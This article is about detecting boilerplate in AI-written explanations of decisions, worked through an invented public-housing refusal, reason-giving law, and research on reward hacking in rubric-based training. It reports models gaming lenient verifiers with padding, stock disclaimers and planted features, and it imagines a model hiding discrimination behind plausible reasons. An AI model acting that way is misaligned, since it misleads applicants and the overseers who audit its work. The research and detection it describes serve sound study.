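# Telling boilerplate from substantive reasoning in AI explanations of decisions

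## What boilerplate is in an explanation of an automated decision

Banks, public agencies and employers use software to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a benefit, a home or a job interview. In many places, rejected applicants have a legal right to a reason. A language model, an AI system that produces text, can write that reason as a fluent letter within seconds. The letter may explain why this application failed, or it may consist of sentences the office could send to anyone it refused.

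Boilerplate is explanation text that would fit many other cases equally well because nothing in it depends on the facts of the case being decided. A substantive explanation states which rules and which facts of the case support the decision, and how they combine. The explainer is the model that writes the explanation. It may be the system that made the decision or a different one.

Text in an explanation is boilerplate if it would not have had to change had the facts of the case been different. Stock wording, the everyday meaning of "boilerplate", is a poor guide to this. A housing office might send the sentence "your assets exceed the limit" five hundred times a year, and it is informative each time if it goes only to people whose assets exceed the limit. A language model can write a new paragraph for every applicant without including any real information. Evaluators call a version of the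 case with one or more facts changed a counterfactual, and much of the work on detecting boilerplate consists of building counterfactuals and checking whether the explanation and the decision change.

### An invented housing case

In an invented example, a family applies for public housing. The housing authority requires that a household earn no more than $60,000 a year, have no more than $100,000 in assets, and not already own a suitable home. This family earns $48,000, has $130,000 in assets, and owns a suitable home. The authority refuses the application.

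Because the rules are exact, the case has a decision function, meaning an exact procedure that maps the facts of a case to an outcome:

refuse if (income > $60,000) or (assets > $100,000) or (owns a suitable home)

The income condition is false here, and the other two are true. Either of the true conditions alone would have produced the refusal. Suppose the authority could send any of four letters.

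- A: "After careful review of all relevant factors, we have concluded that your application does not meet our eligibility criteria."
- B: "We have refused your application because your household income of $48,000 is too high for this programme."
- C: "We have refused your application because your assets of $130,000 exceed the limit of $100,000."
- D: "We have refused your application on two grounds. Your assets of $130,000 exceed the limit of $100,000, and you already own a suitable home. Each ground is enough for a refusal on its own."

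Letter A is boilerplate because it could be sent to any other refused family without changing a word. Letter B looks more personal but is arguably worse. The income figure is copied correctly from the family's file, but the reason for refusal is false because $48,000 is within the limit. A family that doesn't know the limit can't catch the error.

Letter C is harder to judge. Everything in it is true, and the ground it gives supports the refusal, but it omits the home. After reading it, the family might pay off a debt, bring its assets down to $95,000 and apply again. The authority would then refuse them a second time because of the home, which only letter D mentions.

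### Who decides and who writes

The same letter can come out of two quite different arrangements, and what an evaluator can check depends on which one is in place.

In the first case, a separate system makes the decision and the language model explains it. The housing authority's rule engine returns "refuse", and the model writes the letter from that outcome, perhaps with the rules and the file as well. Because the decision function is outside the model, an evaluator can check the letter against it, which is easy with three rules.

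An automated decision is harder to explain when it comes from a complicated score. *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration* (Pasquale and Malgieri, 2024) describes a hypothetical scoring system for US disability benefits. Software awards points for words in a claim, and an applicant needs, say, 100 points to qualify. Evidence that the applicant can walk subtracts 50 points, but only 25 if the record adds that they need a walker and can manage no more than 300 feet. Machine learning then finds exceptions to that deduction, and exceptions to the exceptions, until nobody can give a readable account of why a particular claim scored 93. Pasquale and Malgieri predict that agencies will then be tempted to have a language model trained on past human-written opinions write a rationale that reads like one of them.

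Pasquale and Malgieri argue that agencies should not do this, partly because they regard language models as next-word predictors that cannot apply law to facts. That premise has become hard to defend, but the objection doesn't depend on it. A model given only the claim and the score can construct a good argument for the outcome, but however well it reasons, it has no information about how the scoring system reached that outcome.

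In the second arrangement, the same model reads the application, refuses it and writes the reasons. The authority may have given the model its three rules, but nothing guarantees that the model followed them, and there is no separate engine whose steps an evaluator could inspect. The evaluator can still check whether the stated reasons support a refusal under the written rules, but this doesn't establish whether those reasons produced the refusal.

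### Four properties that come apart

People who call an explanation good may have any of four things in mind.

Specificity, the opposite of boilerplate, means that the text depends on the facts of the case. An explanation has warrant completeness if it states all the required rules, condition judgments (such as "$130,000 is over the limit") and evidence, and combines them correctly into the decision. A useful explanation helps the person fix the problem, contest the decision or give up with good reason. One measurable part of usefulness is recourse validity, which means that some change to the cited facts the person may change would reverse the decision. A faithful explanation reflects what led the model to its decision. In the narrating arrangement, where a rule engine or score makes the decision, a faithful explanation reflects how that engine or score reached it.

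Here is how the four letters fare if a rule engine made the decision and tested all three rules.

| Letter | Specific | Complete | Useful to the family | Faithful to the engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | No | Too vague to be wrong |
| B | Yes | No | Misleading | No |
| C | Yes | No, omits the home | Partly | Partly |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The properties don't always rise together. They nearly do in this story, but small changes to it are enough to separate them.

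Suppose the authority has run out of homes and refuses every application it receives in March with the letter "We have no homes available and are refusing all applications this month." This letter is boilerplate by the definition above, because it uses no facts about the family. It is also faithful, because the decision was crude and didn't use any such facts either. An evaluator who marks the letter down and rewards a more personal one would be rewarding made-up reasons. Letter B, by contrast, is specific down to the dollar but wrong about the cause.

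A more complete explanation can also be less faithful to the computation. Many rule engines stop at the first failed test. If the authority's engine checks assets before home ownership, it refuses this family on assets and never checks home ownership. Letter C then reports exactly what the engine did. Letter D is still the better letter to receive, but it includes a ground the engine never used.

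The most awkward case arises when one model both decides and explains. Suppose the model refuses the family because of their surname and then writes letter D. Every sentence of D is true and the rules do support the refusal, so the letter fully justifies the decision but gives a false account of how the model reached it. Rereading the letter can't reveal this, so researchers distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. To test faithfulness, they have to intervene on the model or its inputs.

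Scholars disagree about whether a good justification must also reflect the reasons the decision-maker actually considered. Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, argue that legal explanation exists to justify a decision, so it should be judged by the quality of the reasons the institution gives, regardless of the decision-maker's inner workings. They add that human officials are also black boxes and tend to fit reasons to decisions afterwards. They are responding to Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023), who held that administrative law looks for reasons the decision-maker actually considered, and that people can at least give theirs when asked.

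Slosser and Olsen have a point about the single case. If the family wants to know whether the refusal was lawful under the three rules, D is enough to tell them. But if the family responds to D by reducing its assets and giving up the home, then applies again, the model will refuse it again because of its surname and give a new pretext. D's justification was true, but it gave the family false expectations about the system and hid the discrimination from anyone auditing the letters. We therefore need to ask separately whether the stated reasons support the decision and whether the model acted on them.

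### Scoring explanations in bulk

An authority that sends thousands of letters can't have an expert study each one, so it will probably write a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often weighted, for scoring texts. A rubric for refusal letters might give three points for citing a fact from the file, three for naming the rule applied and one for a courteous tone. The scorer may be a person or an LLM judge, which is a large language model (LLM) asked to score or compare texts, usually with a rubric.

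Either kind of scorer can end up checking for signs that a criterion is met instead of checking the criterion itself. A rubric cue is a surface feature, such as a phrase, citation or heading, that a scorer treats as such a sign. A dollar figure is a cue for "cites a fact from the file", and the phrase "after careful review" may be a cue for diligence. Letter B would get the three points for citing a fact and might well get the three for naming a rule, unless the scorer looked up the income limit.

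To find out how well a scoring method separates good explanations from bad ones, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The name comes from a graph, but the number has a plain meaning: it is the chance that the method ranks a random good item above a random bad one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In symbols, with s for the score and ties counting half,

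AUROC = P(s(good) > s(bad)) + ½ P(s(good) = s(bad))

If a detector gives three substantive letters scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two boilerplate letters 0.6 and 0.2, there are six ways to pair a substantive letter with a boilerplate one. The substantive letter scores higher in five of the six pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC measures only ranking, so it can't be used on its own to set the pass mark. It also depends on what the researchers meant by "good", so a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 for specificity might do no better than chance on faithfulness.

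### Legal duties to give reasons

Courts complained about boilerplate long before language models could write it. Richard Posner, then a judge on the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, made a well-known complaint in *Christine Bjornson v. Michael Astrue* (2012), which reviewed the refusal of disability benefits to a woman with severe chronic headaches. The administrative law judge, who hears such claims within the agency, had pasted in a template paragraph that the Social Security Administration supplied. It began "After careful consideration of the evidence" and found the claimant's account of her symptoms not credible so far as it conflicted with the administrative law judge's assessment of her ability to work. When the appeal judges asked the government's lawyer what the template meant, the lawyer admitted to not knowing.

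Posner had two objections. The first, about specificity, was that such language gives no clue to how the official weighed the testimony. He quoted an earlier ruling from another court that the agency had used a similar paragraph against numerous claimants without tying it to evidence in the record. The second, which is close to a complaint about faithfulness, was that the template got the reasoning backwards. Its wording implies that the official first decides what the claimant can do and then uses the answer to judge her honesty, but in this case doubts about her honesty had led to the finding that she could work.

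Stock phrases alone don't invalidate a decision. In FindLaw's text of *Alan J. Best v. Nancy A. Berryhill*, an order from 2018, the same court upheld a refusal in which the official had found the claimant "not fully credible". The claimant relied on Bjornson because the official had announced her conclusion before discussing some of the medical evidence. The judges rejected this argument. The decision ran to 19 pages, and the official had supported her finding with the doctor's notes on the claimant's mobility and with reports from the claimant and his wife about his daily activities.

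Officials use templates partly because of how review works. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that as government grew more technical, courts that could not redo an agency's expert work relied increasingly on procedural proxies, such as a written record and stated reasons. If a reviewer mainly checks that reasons are present, the easiest way to comply is to produce text that looks like reasons.

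US credit law goes further and prescribes what the reasons must contain. The rules are in *§ 1002.9 Notifications* of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and is administered by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). A creditor who refuses an application must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them, and the statement must indicate the principal ones. It is not enough to cite internal standards or policies, or to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, so a lender could not lawfully use letter A as its statement of reasons.

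The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, also requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a lender scores an application and refuses it on the score, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If the application passes that stage and a loan officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. For an engine that stops at the first failed test, this points towards C rather than D.

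A creditor must give every principal reason for its decision, though the CFPB considers that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The creditor does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can simply list "length of residence" as a reason. A compliant notice can therefore fall well short of a substantive explanation, which has to state the rule and how the grounds combine.

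A known scoring formula does not always yield a single list of principal reasons. The commentary accepts two methods. A creditor may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who barely passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Suppose an applicant scores 10 points for length of residence and 30 for income. People who barely passed average 25 and 40, so the shortfalls are 15 and 10, and residence comes first. All applicants average 14 and 42, so the shortfalls are 4 and 12, and income comes first. Both lists are lawful, so a checker that accepts only one would mark down an honest notice that used the other method.

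These duties remain in place, although the CFPB withdrew two circulars on refusal notices on 12 May 2025, one on credit decisions based on complex algorithms and one on the use of sample forms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). Withdrawing guidance does not change the regulation. The agency then amended Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026, but the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, not the duty to give specific reasons.

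The leading case in the European Union is C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment had found her credit standing insufficient. She asked for the logic behind the assessment. The Austrian court that referred the case considered that the information she received contradicted the facts, because it showed very good credit standing while the actual profiling had classed her as not creditworthy. An explanation that contradicts the decision in this way is a very clear failure of faithfulness.

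The CJEU held that the General Data Protection Regulation gives people in this position a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, however complex these are. Handing over an algorithm or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy the right, however accurate it is, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that the Austrian court might accept a counterfactual account, telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result. For the housing family, such an account would have to show that lowering their assets changes nothing while they own the home. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must give the protected material to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person can see.

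Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act adds a right to obtain from the organisation using a high-risk AI system "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies to most of the uses listed in Annex III, which include employment and access to essential services. Under the recital on the article, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and the article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

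The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act appears to be in force already. It was originally scheduled to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation published in July 2026 postponed much of the Act. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the obligations in sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Article 86 lies outside that chapter, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) confirms that the general date of 2 August 2026 stands. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a company could argue that the right covers no systems until December 2027.

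## How training on rubrics produces formulaic explanations

A housing authority that scores its letters with a rubric can also use the scores to train the model that writes them. AI developers already do this for medical advice, research summaries and other open-ended writing, and call it rubric-based reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A program can often check whether an answer in mathematics or coding is right, but no such program exists for a good explanation, so developers use a rubric and an LLM judge instead. Researchers usually call this judge the verifier.

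### From checklist to reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) set out an early version of the method, in which every prompt has its own list of weighted criteria. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. The verifier gives each answer a yes or a no on each criterion.
3. A program combines the verdicts into a single reward for each answer.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

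If w is the weight of a criterion, and g is 1 when the verifier says the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward for an answer judged on d criteria is

R = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w_d g_d) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_d)

Some rubrics also list faults. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) credit an answer with the weight of each fault it avoids, so the reward still lies between 0 and 1. There are other ways to combine the verdicts, but *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes summing or averaging as the default.

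Suppose the housing authority trains its model with this invented rubric.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1. Says that the authority assessed the application against its eligibility rules | 3 |
| 2. Tells the applicant how to appeal | 2 |
| 3. Is courteous and clearly laid out | 2 |
| 4. Identifies the facts in the file that led to the refusal and the rules they broke | 3 |

A formulaic letter thanks the family for applying, says that the authority has carefully assessed the application against its eligibility rules, says with regret that the application does not meet them, and explains how to appeal. It meets every criterion except the fourth, the only one that requires the facts of the case, and scores (3 + 2 + 2 + 0) / 10 = 0.7. A blunt note saying "Your assets are $30,000 over the limit and you already own a suitable home" meets only the fourth and scores 0.3.

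Most of the studies described here use GRPO (group relative policy optimization) to update the model. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the model writes two formulaic letters and two blunt notes, and the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.2, the formulaic letters get +1 and the notes −1. The update then makes the model less likely to write the blunt notes, although only they contained any information for the family.

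A letter that met all four criteria would score 1.0 and beat both, so the authority's rubric doesn't reward the formulaic letter most. But training can only reinforce what the model writes, and the first three criteria are much easier to meet than the fourth. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) makes this argument about clinical advice. Under a weighted sum, a criterion's points don't depend on how hard it is to meet, so a reminder to drink fluids can add as much to the score as the right decision about whether a patient needs emergency care.

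That paper first tested the incentive by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a paraphrase moved it. Training a small model on this reward raised its score on the kind of criteria used in training from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on criteria that physicians had written, which the training did not use, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

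None of the studies in this section trained a model to explain refusals. They mostly concern general answers to questions in medicine and science, and the models they trained are small. Applying their results to explanations of decisions is therefore an inference, but it seems reasonable because the reward would have the same form. The size of the effect could be quite different, because criterion 4 can be checked against three exact housing rules, which makes it easier to verify than most medical claims.

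### Credit that stronger judges refuse

A rising reward may mean that the answers are improving, or only that the model has found what the verifier will accept, which researchers call reward hacking. To tell the two apart, Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model four times, on 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, with either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B).

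A reference panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers on the same rubrics but had no influence on the training. On answers from the untrained model, the strong verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of verdicts in both domains. The weak verifier agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its mistakes were passing answers that the panel failed. In science, 20% of its verdicts were mistakes of this kind, and only 4% were the reverse.

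The researchers' main measure is the exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps they listed the criteria that the verifier now credited but had not credited at the previous check, and asked what share of them the whole panel rejected. In symbols, N is 1 for a newly credited criterion and J is 1 if all three panel judges reject it, and

exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN

where the sums run over all criteria and prompts. If the verifier newly credits criteria with a total weight of 10, and the panel unanimously rejects criteria weighing 4, the rate is 40%. One dissenting panel judge is enough to stop a credit from counting as wrong, so the measure is conservative.

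Under the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end of the medical run, about two thirds of the new credit was for things that no panel judge thought the answers had done. Under the strong verifier, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, did no better under the weak verifier, as their rates also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

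The panel also consists of language models, so it could miss the same errors as the verifiers. Two results reduce this concern. On a separate set of answers, the panel judges agreed with medical and science experts about as closely as human graders usually agree with each other. And on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong verifier kept nearly all of its gain. But the researchers ran each configuration only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

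They also examined why the verifiers had wrongly given credit. GPT-5.4 described the structural mistake in each of 53,447 of these cases, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three categories. The refusal letters in the table are invented.

| Family of error | Share | How it could happen with a refusal letter |
|---|---|---|
| Partial compound: the criterion has several parts and the verifier accepts some of them | 36.0% | The criterion requires the asset limit and the family's own figure. The letter gives only the limit. |
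| Implicit as explicit: the verifier credits something the answer never states | 34.6% | The criterion requires a statement that assets are over the limit. The letter says "your finances do not meet our requirements". |
| Imprecise verification: the verifier accepts a related idea or the general topic | 29.4% | The criterion requires the rule on owning a suitable home. The letter talks about housing need. |

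The grading instructions already told every verifier to fail an answer that missed any part of a criterion, so clearer instructions on that point would probably not have helped much. The weak verifier gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that checking text against criteria is hard in general, not just for one model.

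Such errors would make the housing authority's problem considerably worse. If the verifier accepts "your finances do not meet our requirements" as identifying the facts, the formulaic letter scores 1.0, and mentioning the $130,000 would not raise the score.

### Why judges with a rubric and judges without one disagreed

Even with a verifier that made no mistakes, training could produce answers that satisfy the rubrics better but are otherwise worse. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong verifier with those from the original model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they were not.

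The judges without rubrics also scored the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training had improved only completeness, the quality the rubrics mostly measured, which rose by about 1.1 points. It had lowered factual correctness by 0.9, relevance by 1.1, conciseness by 2.9 and overall quality by about 1.

An LLM classifier sorted the 12,956 criteria from 500 of the prompts into two broad types. Presence-based criteria, which carried 90.2% of the weight, reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer. Absence-based criteria, which carried 8.6%, penalise faults, such as false statements or invented eligibility rules. Over training, the share of presence-based criteria that the answers met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers also nearly tripled in length.

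The imbalance is understandable, because a rubric writer can easily list what a good answer should mention but can't list every way an answer can be misleading, padded or subtly false.

Stock disclaimers are especially suited to criteria that check whether something is present. "Consult a healthcare provider before taking any action" fits after almost any medical answer, and a model can add it without understanding the question. Criteria requiring safety disclaimers improved more than any other category, from 25.6% met to 60.4%, while those requiring a specific factual assertion rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%. In a refusal letter, the equivalents would be "you have the right to appeal" and "we considered all relevant factors". The first is useful, and the authority should include it in every letter, but it does not explain the refusal.

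This evidence is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model on rubrics with a different balance to see whether the harm went away. On HealthBench, whose rubrics give absence-based criteria 22.5% of the weight, the pattern was the same but weaker, and overall quality fell by about a quarter of a point. But the model had not trained on those rubrics, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

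Some criteria ask for formulaic text. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a training rubric for a question about the age at which children typically suffer nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. The rubric gives credit for the exact phrase "ligament laxity", for a section titled "Upper Age Limit", and for using each of two synonyms at least twice. Because the criteria themselves require these surface features, even a perfect verifier would reward them. The researchers found that late in ordinary training on such rubrics, answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and that in science every answer ran until it hit the length limit.

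### Producing reward hacking on purpose

In ordinary training, nobody knows which of a verifier's preferences the model is exploiting, or when it began. In June 2026, Wang, Hao and colleagues avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting the preference themselves. One judge scored each answer on its rubric. A second judge looked for a single irrelevant feature and added a bonus of 0.5 if it was there. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model eight times, once for each feature on each of two datasets, one of medical questions and one of general instructions.

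Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The combined reward kept climbing while the score from the first judge stalled or fell. In the medical run with a bonus for self-praise, the model ended at 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for a model trained without the bonus and 42.8 for the untrained model.

Exploitation began anywhere from step 68, for blessing phrases in the medical data, to step 478, for self-praise in the general data. Features that appeared about as often in good early answers as in bad ones were exploited soonest. Self-praise, which was more common in the bad ones, took longest. Good refusal letters, too, often contain phrases like "after careful review", so a model would probably learn quickly to exploit such phrases if its verifier over-rewarded them.

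Wang and colleagues also built an agent to detect the onset from training logs. The logs included the prompts, answers, overall scores and rubrics, but didn't show which feature earned the bonus. The best version of the agent found the problem in all six runs and placed the onset an average of 20 steps from the reference point. Monitors that looked at one step at a time missed the problem in three runs. Each answer may look fluent on its own, so a shortcut often shows only when someone compares early answers with late ones. Boilerplate in general is likewise much easier to spot in fifty letters than in one. But the test was fairly easy, because each run had a single planted preference, while real verifiers have many that overlap.

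Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They showed the model the rubric, let it write answers, and then measured how much less likely the same model was to write those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks while the model is learning what the criteria are meant to teach. Under the weak verifier, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked, while the verifier's own scores rose almost to the end of training.

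### What the remedies achieve

Using a stronger verifier helps considerably. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, it reduced the fall in overall quality, as rated without a rubric, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even in the best case, though, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) takes a contrary view, and its subtitle describes training as robust to erroneous rewards. The effect of errors probably depends largely on whether they are random or consistent. Random errors should partly cancel out over thousands of answers, but a verifier that credits the same shortcut every time trains the model to use it.

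Another approach is to keep the model from relying on any one criterion. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes rubric exploitation as a kind of overfitting, in which the model adapts too closely to one fixed version of the rubric. Yang and colleagues propose rubric dropout, which removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step. The same reduced rubric applies to all answers to a prompt, so their scores remain comparable.

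The researchers used a stronger judge to score answers to questions from outside the training data. In ordinary training of an 8-billion-parameter model on medical prompts, that judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training verifier's score on the same answers climbed to 72%. Dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The largest gains across model sizes were 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. Dropping near-duplicate criteria as groups added another 0.8 to 2.8 points. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

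Those gains come from a slower decline after the peak, since the peaks themselves hardly changed. The ordinary science run peaked at 67.5%, so a team that stopped it there would have done better than one that kept training with dropout. Dropout is mainly useful to teams that can't afford to run the stronger judge they would need to tell when to stop.

Dropout also wouldn't fix the housing authority's rubric. With criterion 1 removed, the formulaic letter scores 4/7 and the blunt note 3/7. Removing criterion 2 or 3 instead gives 5/8 against 3/8, and with criterion 4 removed, the note scores zero. The formulaic letter scores higher whichever criterion is removed because it meets several easy ones, and dropout works best against shortcuts that depend on one.

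Changing how the criteria combine addresses that weakness more directly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes sorting the criteria into a few groups and giving credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it, with no credit if the answer has a serious failure such as delaying urgent care. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well short of the untrained model's 54.1. If the housing authority grouped criteria 1 and 4, the formulaic letter would drop from 0.7 to 0.4, but the blunt note would drop to zero for leaving out a sentence that the family hardly needs, so the results depend heavily on who chooses the groups.

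Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, point out that the usual reward measures only how much of the desired content an answer covers. They add a second measure, the share of its sentences that are both correct and necessary, and combine the two so that a high score on one can't make up for a very low score on the other. The trained model's win rate against the original rose from 10.6% to 68.0% on medical questions. This is a large effect, but the method counts a sentence as necessary if it helps to meet the rubric, so it removes other padding and keeps boilerplate that the rubric rewards. For example, "We have carefully assessed your application" would count as necessary under criterion 1.

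The rubric itself can also be improved. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RubricArmor, that looks for loopholes in a rubric before training starts. One model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, another confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and the original rubric checks only the name. After up to seven rounds of revision, the rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. Models trained on the revised rubrics came out best in 13 of 15 comparisons. The researchers did not measure reward hacking during training, so the evidence that the method reduces it is indirect. Once a weak verifier has passed the formulaic letter on criterion 4, the letter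 is the kind of bad answer that would help this method revise the housing rubric.

Automatically written rubrics can also reward made-up answers. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) built 169 tasks in which the evidence can't support the kind of answer requested. One task was to give the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents contain no such figure. The generated rubric awarded points for "0.0%", treating a lack of trials as evidence of no effect. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100, while an honest one that explained the gap in the evidence scored 36.

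Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 of these tasks, and depending on the model, between 8% and 26% of the rubrics let a dishonest answer score at least as well as an honest one. Those rates depend heavily on which model decides what counts as dishonest. Different checking models judged between 33% and 76% of the same 45 attacks successful. Rubrics based on a written statement of what the evidence allowed did not fail in any of 45 hard cases.

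The housing authority's rubric has the same flaw. In a month when there are no homes to give, a letter stating that reason would fail criterion 4, while a letter falsely giving the family's income as the reason might pass.

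## Rules that inspect the wording and structure

The easiest way to look for boilerplate is to run a program over the text of the explanation. The program has no access to the housing rules or the family's file, so it can't test whether the stated reasons support the refusal. At most, it has a list of phrases or a collection of other letters to compare the text with.

| Method | What goes in | What the program computes | What comes out |
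|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | The letter and a list of phrases | Whether each phrase occurs | Pass or fail |
| Template matching | The letter and earlier letters | How similar the wording is | A number from 0 to 1 |
| Repeated-phrase score | The letter and many earlier letters | Share of words in sentences with very common phrases | A percentage |
| Specificity score | The letter | Names, amounts and dates per word | A rate |
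| Field check | An explanation in set fields | Whether each field has content | Pass or fail |

### Phrase lists and templates

A phrase list can forbid or require wording. If the housing authority forbids "after careful review", it will catch letter A, at least until the explainer writes "following thorough consideration" instead. If it requires a dollar amount and the word "because", it will reject letter A but accept letter B, which gives as its reason an income that is within the limit. It will also reject letter D, the best of the four, which gives its reasons without using "because".

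Template matching compares whole letters. One common measure, cosine similarity, turns each text into a list of word counts, x and y:

similarity = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The numerator multiplies the two counts for each word and adds up the results. The denominator corrects for text length. Texts that use the same words in the same proportions score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0.

Two copies of letter A score 1. If the neighbours have $145,000 in assets and receive letter C with that figure in it, the two versions of letter C differ by only one word and score 18/19, or about 0.95. A threshold low enough to catch lightly reworded copies of A would probably catch these too, although each states exactly which limit the family exceeded.

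Similar wording can be a virtue. In *Textual analysis and international financial reporting*, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2015) used cosine similarity to measure the comparability of companies' annual reports, and counted a high score in a report's favour. Companies in similar circumstances should report them similarly, and families refused on the same ground should presumably get similar letters. But Lang and Stice-Lawrence acknowledged that similar text may also make unlike cases look alike.

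### Repeated phrases in company reports

The same study contains one of the main measures of boilerplate. Accounting regulators had long complained that annual reports were full of standard text. Lang and Stice-Lawrence collected English-language reports from more than 15,000 companies in 42 countries outside the United States, covering 1998 to 2011, and looked for sentences so common that they were unlikely to be informative. In outline, the method has four steps:

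1. List every run of four consecutive words within a sentence.
2. Work out what share of the reports from the company's home country contain each run.
3. Flag every sentence with a run that occurs in at least 60% of those reports.
4. Remove the flag from any sentence with a run that occurs in more than 80% of them, or in at least 75% of the reports from all countries.

The score is then

boilerplate score = 100 × (words in flagged sentences) / (all words)

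The fourth step is needed because the most common runs turned out to be mostly ordinary grammar, such as "as a result of", or wording that regulations require. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) applied a similar measure to 75,991 US annual reports. In the median report, about 29% of the words were in boilerplate sentences.

Lang and Stice-Lawrence inspected the phrases their method picked out, but they validated the score mainly against what happened in the market. Companies with less boilerplate later tended to have more easily traded shares, more analysts following them and more institutional investors. When many countries made companies adopt international accounting standards in 2005, the companies whose reports gained the most boilerplate and complexity got little or no benefit. The researchers were wary of claiming that boilerplate caused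 any of this. Their results suggest that the score tracks something investors care about, on average, in documents tens of thousands of words long, but they don't show that it can classify a 19-word letter.

Applying the rule to the four housing letters requires an archive of earlier letters, so this example uses three invented archives. In each archive, some letters copy letter A, and the rest open with "We have refused your application" and then give varying reasons. No other run of four words appears in at least 60% of the letters in any archive.

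| Archive | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% copy A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% copy A | 0% | 100% | 100% | 24% |
| 90% copy A | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

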